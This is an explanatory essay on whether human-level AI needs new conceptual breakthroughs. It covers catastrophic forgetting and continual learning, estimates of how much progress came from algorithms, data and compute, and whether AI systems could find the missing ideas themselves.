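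### Why new learning overwrites old

People also keep learning all their lives. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use. Their weights stay fixed until engineers collect new data and train the models again.

The obvious solution is to keep training the model as it works, but this tends to damage what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 4, and then the sums that contain a 2. As it learned the second set, it quickly forgot the first, whereas children who move on to adding 2 don't forget how to add 1.

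This happens because a network stores many things in the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has correctly learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1). It then has to learn to answer 3 to the input (1, 0), for which it gives 1. The second input is zero, so backpropagation changes only w₁, and stops when w₁ reaches 3. The network now answers (1, 0) correctly, but its answer to (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

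For a network this simple, one training step changes the answer to the old input by

η × (correct new answer − current answer) × (x_new · x_old)

where η is the step size and the last part multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds the results. If the inputs have nothing in common, that part is zero and nothing is forgotten. But then nothing learned about one input helps with the other either. Networks generalize for the same reason that they forget.

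Forgetting can be avoided, though. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both right answers, and the network would have reached them if it had alternated between the two problems instead of practising only the new one. Mixing old examples with new ones in this way is called replay. *DYNA* (2026) also describes elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The penalty must be large enough to prevent forgetting but small enough to let the network learn new tasks.

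Brains may use replay too. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, often during sleep. The cortex learns slowly, so it can fit the new memories among the old ones. If they are right, engineers already know at least part of how brains avoid forgetting.

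### Notes instead of new weights

Most AI products avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. The simplest substitute for lasting learning is a long context, which lets the model draw on a large amount of text while it works. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did less well from Kalamang into English.

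Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested how other models use this kind of book. Nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. The models seem to have learned Kalamang mostly by similarity to examples, even though the book also explained the rules.

When the conversation ends, the model is no better at Kalamang than before. A context also fills up. Someone who hears, reads and writes 20,000 words in a working day gets through about 26,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would last less than eight weeks. After that, the system has to drop or summarize some of the text.

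Developers therefore let models save notes, or use retrieval, which searches documents stored outside the model for whatever looks relevant. *DYNA* stores new facts as a network of linked entries and never changes the model, so the model can't forget what it learned in training. These methods work well for facts, such as a customer's address or the reason a team abandoned a plan. GPT-6 Astra scored much better on the games with full memory, which shows how much good records can matter.

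Skills are harder to write down. In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for the last student to play well. Patel thinks language models face much the same problem when they work for someone, and he expects this to delay their usefulness.

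The comparison is a little unfair, because a model reading notes already has a lot of skill, while his students have none. A trained saxophonist could do a lot with a page of notes about a particular band. How much a model loses by relying on notes must depend on how much the job differs from what it learned in training.

### Recent methods, and who expects a breakthrough

Several recent methods do change the weights and cause much less forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a network with a large bank of memory entries, only a few of which are active at a time. When they taught it new facts, they changed only the entries that were much more active for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they retrained the whole network on the same facts.

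Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in the same year that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on other people's examples. A model that learns from its own attempts changes its behaviour less, because it mainly becomes more likely to do things it could already do. In January 2026 some of the same researchers extended this to cases without a reward. One copy of the model sees a demonstration and acts as the teacher. Another copy attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its answers towards those the teacher would give. In effect, the model learns to do unaided what it could already do with an example in its context. It learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

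These results are promising, but they come from small models and short sequences of tasks. A person in a new job, by contrast, picks up hundreds of small skills over years without being told which experiences are worth learning from. Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning helps, as the title of *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows.

Dupoux and colleagues think this calls for a new design. Engineers now decide what data to collect, when to train and which method to use, so they say a model's learning has been "outsourced" to people. They propose a system with one part that learns by watching, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when to use each and when to replay old memories. They call it a blueprint that needs substantial further work, so it describes what they think is missing but doesn't show that the design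 would work. LeCun, one of the three, says in *Learning Abstractions* that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Sutton also expects continual learning to need new methods, and Hassabis lists it among the abilities that today's systems lack.

Amodei, by contrast, thinks broad training and long contexts may be enough. Developers can also gather experience from many deployed copies of a model and use it to train the next one. A person can't learn this way, and it could spread a lesson from one workplace to thousands. But much of what an employee learns is confidential or specific to one office, so it may never reach the developer. Even if it did, the office would have to wait months for the new model.

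The 2025 and 2026 methods weaken the case for a breakthrough, because they reduce forgetting by adjusting familiar kinds of training. They do much less to help models decide what to learn. Engineers still make that decision for their models, while babies seem to make it themselves from their first months.

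## How much of past progress came from new ideas

How AI got this far is evidence about whether human-level AI needs another breakthrough. If most of the progress since 2012 came from bigger computers and steady refinement, more of the same might be enough, but if it came from a few new ideas, progress could stall until someone has another. It is hard to tell which is true because the new ideas and the bigger computers arrived together.

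### The main steps since 2012

Histories of modern AI often begin in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. The last column of the table shows whether each step counts as a breakthrough.

| Year | Step | What changed | Breakthrough? |
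|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | A large network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs | No, mostly scaling |
| 2015 | Residual connections | Each block of layers adds its result to its input, which let engineers train networks with over 100 layers | Probably |
| 2017 | Transformer | Attention replaced the running memory of earlier language networks | Probably, but estimates of its value vary widely |
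| 2018–2020 | Large-scale pretraining | One network learned from general text, then handled many tasks | Perhaps at first, then scaling |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind trained a smaller network on more text with the same computation | No, a refinement |
| 2022 | Human feedback | Models learned from people's rankings of their replies | Disputed |
| 2024–2025 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Models earned rewards for right answers after long chains of thought | Disputed |

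AlexNet shows how much old ideas can achieve. Researchers had trained similar networks with backpropagation since the 1980s. Krizhevsky and his colleagues added some refinements, but they also had far more photographs than earlier researchers and two fast graphics cards to process them.

Pretraining is harder to classify. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. That improvement came from scaling, since GPT-3 had nearly the same design and over 100 times as many weights. But someone first had to see that predicting text could teach general skills, which Rothschild would call a conceptual leap.

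To train a model with human feedback, OpenAI asked people to rank its replies, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used those predictions as rewards. People preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method looks like a breakthrough because it improved the replies more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks when its prompt contained good examples, so the new training may mostly have taught models to use abilities they already had.

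Researchers have a similar dispute about reasoning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct final answers, and its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from about 16 to 71 percent. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University then found that models without this training generally solved at least as many problems as models with it when given hundreds of attempts at each problem. This suggests that the training mainly made models choose methods they could already find by luck. Still, making an ability reliable can amount to creating it, because a student who finds the right answer once in 200 attempts, and can't tell which attempt it was, can't really solve the problem.

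Some ideas work only above a certain scale. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that human feedback and reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. When an idea and greater scale are useful only together, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Researchers have tried to divide it anyway, by multiplying yearly growth rates. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, use three:

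- Hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year.
- Spending: investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Algorithms: better methods need about a third of the computation to get the same result, which is like having 3 times as much.

Multiplying the three factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 to be conservative. This is the yearly growth factor for effective compute, the amount of computation that older methods would have needed to match the performance of newer ones.

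Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes. The natural logarithm of 11.25 is about 2.42. Hardware contributes 0.41 of that (17 percent), spending 0.92 (38 percent) and algorithms 1.10 (45 percent). But "algorithms" includes anything that saves computation, such as cleaner data or a better step size, so new ideas account for less than 45 percent.

One of the main estimates behind the factor of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this kind:

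L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is its number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. To measure progress, Ho and his colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if later models were larger and had been trained on more text than they really were. They found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, so methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

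From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times. Over the same years, the computation developers actually used grew about a million times. In a separate calculation, the researchers credited 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to better methods.

Predicting text is only one measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Tests quickly become too easy to distinguish between new models, so the researchers combined 38 of them into a single scale:

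score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is now the difficulty of a test, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If one group of models took an easy test and a medium one, and another group took the medium test and a hard one, the shared medium test puts all the models and tests on one scale. This method's main estimate is that algorithms improve by a factor of about 6 a year. Using 6 instead of 3 raises algorithms' share of the growth from 45 to 58 percent.

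These numbers are very uncertain. Ho, who helped lead both studies, now guesses about 10 times a year and gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If the growth estimates for hardware and spending stay the same, that range puts the share due to algorithms between a third and three quarters. Several sources arrive at 3 or 4 times a year, but their agreement may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of these figures concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

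### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains from algorithms largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found nearly the opposite. They trained small networks with and without particular improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Most reduced the computation needed by less than half. Changes that they tested together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the factor of 21.7 that their separate savings would suggest.

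The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the leading earlier design, which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

An advantage like this can grow for years without any new ideas. Suppose a design at first saves a factor of 8 in computation over an older one, and that factor doubles whenever computation grows tenfold. After six tenfold increases, the factor is 8 × 2⁶ = 512. Someone who compared each year's best model with the old design would think algorithms were improving steadily, although engineers had only bought more computers.

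When Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the computing budgets of 2023, they got these savings:

| Change | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of network size and text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |

These factors multiply to about 3,400 (the paper gives 3,360, before rounding). On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and Chinchilla for 16 percent, together 88 percent. Only the transformer is a real candidate for a breakthrough. Chinchilla was hardly a new idea, since it corrected a 2020 OpenAI formula that had put too much of any extra computation into larger networks and too little into more text.

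The figure of 352 is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The largest network in the study had 29 million weights, and the researchers extrapolated the LSTM's results to about 100,000 times as much computation as they had tested, so a small error in the slope would change the figure greatly. But the earlier study, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, can't rule out the researchers' account. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve smoothly over time, so their main formula could not have detected a few large jumps. When they tried formulas in which the benefits of scale changed over time, some fitted the data about as well.

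If Gundlach and colleagues are right, treating algorithms, hardware and spending as separate factors is misleading. Much of the factor of 3 would disappear if spending stopped growing, because the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation used.

### How much came from better data

Another possible explanation is better training data, which all these calculations leave out. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later Chinese model. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on a test about obscure forum posts from 2008, but because nobody runs that test, Qwen3 looks more efficient at everything.

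Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by combining model designs and collections of text from different years, such as a 2019 design with 2025 text or a 2025 design with 2019 text. They found that better text had cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 over those years, while better designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two would give.

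These experiments were also small, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also think that computation saved is the wrong measure of a design's value. Many design improvements stop training from breaking down or running out of memory, which lets engineers use more computers at once. The transformer made this easier than the LSTM did, because it can process all the tokens in a training text at the same time. On this view, some of the credit that Ho and colleagues gave to scaling in 2024 belongs to the ideas that made scaling possible.

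### What this means for the next breakthrough

The definition of a breakthrough asks what people could realistically have done without the new idea. These estimates allow a rough answer. Computation in the largest training runs has grown about 4 times a year, so an idea that saves a factor of m is worth this many years of growth:

ln m / ln 4

The 2024 study estimated the transformer's saving at about 7 times, with a range from 3 to 46. That is equivalent to about 1.4 years, which makes the transformer look like a modest head start, because the LSTM would soon have reached the transformer's earlier performance. The other estimate, 352 times, is equivalent to more than four years. On that estimate the transformer looks like a breakthrough, because companies might not have kept spending so much on a weaker technology.

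The estimates also lead to different reasons to expect continued progress. If gains come from many small improvements, progress doesn't depend on any particular idea and should continue as long as researchers keep finding more. If gains come mostly from the transformer, present methods can still improve with more computation, but a limit on computation would slow both kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future gains may then depend on finding a fundamentally new design.

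History is almost no help in estimating how long that would take. Suppose such changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and one arrived in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The usual 95 percent range for the average wait then runs from 2 years to more than 400. AI also has far more researchers now than in 2012, which could shorten the wait, although later ideas may be harder to find.

If most past progress came from better data, developers may run short of data before ideas. There is a limit to how much they can gain by filtering the web again. Artificial data and practice tasks can supply more training material, but mainly for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

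These studies compare how much computation different models need to predict text or pass tests, not whether scaling can supply a missing ability. They also mostly leave out the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains. One estimate equates the first reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. That is useful for comparing average scores, but no amount of additional text would let a transformer follow an arbitrarily long shell game in a single pass, if the conjecture behind that result is true.

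### Extending present methods or replacing them

Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that today's combination of pretraining, further training and chains of thought is not enough for human-level AI. They define human-level as matching an ordinary person on most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than the one used here. They write that researchers could either extend present methods by adding continual learning, longer memory or better decision-making, or replace them with a completely new design or training procedure, perhaps one that learns through trial and error from the start.

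They think present methods will need some extensions but may develop fairly smoothly to human level and beyond. They don't rule out that some faults need larger changes. For example, a model that learns to act by reading about other people's actions may confuse what it did with what it observed. They expect researchers to replace present methods mainly if extending them stops working.

A breakthrough can extend old methods without replacing the transformer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning did this and may have been a breakthrough, and continual learning could be another. So someone can expect transformers to last and still think that AI needs a major new idea.

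Surveys of researchers also blur the distinction between breakthroughs and steady refinement. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, published a report that included a survey with 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academia. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling alone would be enough. It does not show that 76 percent thought a breakthrough was needed, because someone who expected steady refinement to be enough could have given the same answer. Those who responded may also have differed from other researchers, and reasoning models were still new at the time.

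*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. A journal published the survey in October 2025, but the 2,778 researchers who took part had answered it in 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an even chance by 2116 that machines could do every occupation.

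Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and people then checked and revised it. The report attributes the later date for automating all labour to the need for companies to adopt the machines. But the survey instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Occupations consist of tasks, so the two questions are nearly equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart. If a change of wording makes that much difference, researchers' forecasts are weak evidence about what AI still needs.

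### Whether AI could find the missing ideas

AI systems might find the missing ideas themselves, and developers say these systems already do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But people set the research priorities, and the system needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

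Both companies measured themselves, and neither figure shows that AI can come up with an important idea. 

Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two cases are too few to show what AI can't do, and stronger models have come out since. But the results suggest that doing the engineering and producing research that experts accept are different abilities.

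AI may therefore speed up refinement before it produces breakthroughs. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by trying options and measuring the results. Ideas that help only at large scale are harder to find this way. In small experiments, Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text does about as well as the formula it replaced, so an AI limited to such experiments could have missed it.

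Some people expect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI methods doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Epoch AI reports that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they may be too high because they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow such a loop but not stop it.

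Genewein and colleagues also discuss a deeper obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier. Present models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained only on text from before Newton, they suggest, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but no person of that time could have done it either. General relativity took many people centuries of experiments, so a fair test would also let AI systems run experiments and use each other's results.

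A smaller test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017, give it computers to run experiments, and ask it to improve on the LSTM. If it came up with something like the transformer, that would be strong evidence that AI can find ideas of this kind. If it failed, that might only be because there was too little text from before 2017 to train a capable model.

### What evidence would help

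Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that should make people reconsider forecasts that human-level AI is far away: AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would show that AI is becoming more capable, but not whether the improvement came from scaling, refinement or a new idea. The second also depends on how people measure the share of research that is automated, because a system could do 90 percent of a project's work, measured in hours, while a person supplied the one idea that mattered.

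Larger experiments would give better evidence of how much past progress came from new ideas. Researchers could train LSTMs and transformers with thousands of times as much computation as Gundlach and colleagues used, and see whether the gap between them keeps growing. They could also repeat Patel and Han's comparison on large models and include reinforcement learning.

Developers could test whether AI needs a breakthrough by increasing only the computation and data used by an existing method and tracking a specific weakness, such as difficulty improving at an unfamiliar job over several months. Steady improvement would be evidence against needing a breakthrough. If the weakness remained after several large increases, and refining the method didn't help either, the case for a new idea would be much stronger.
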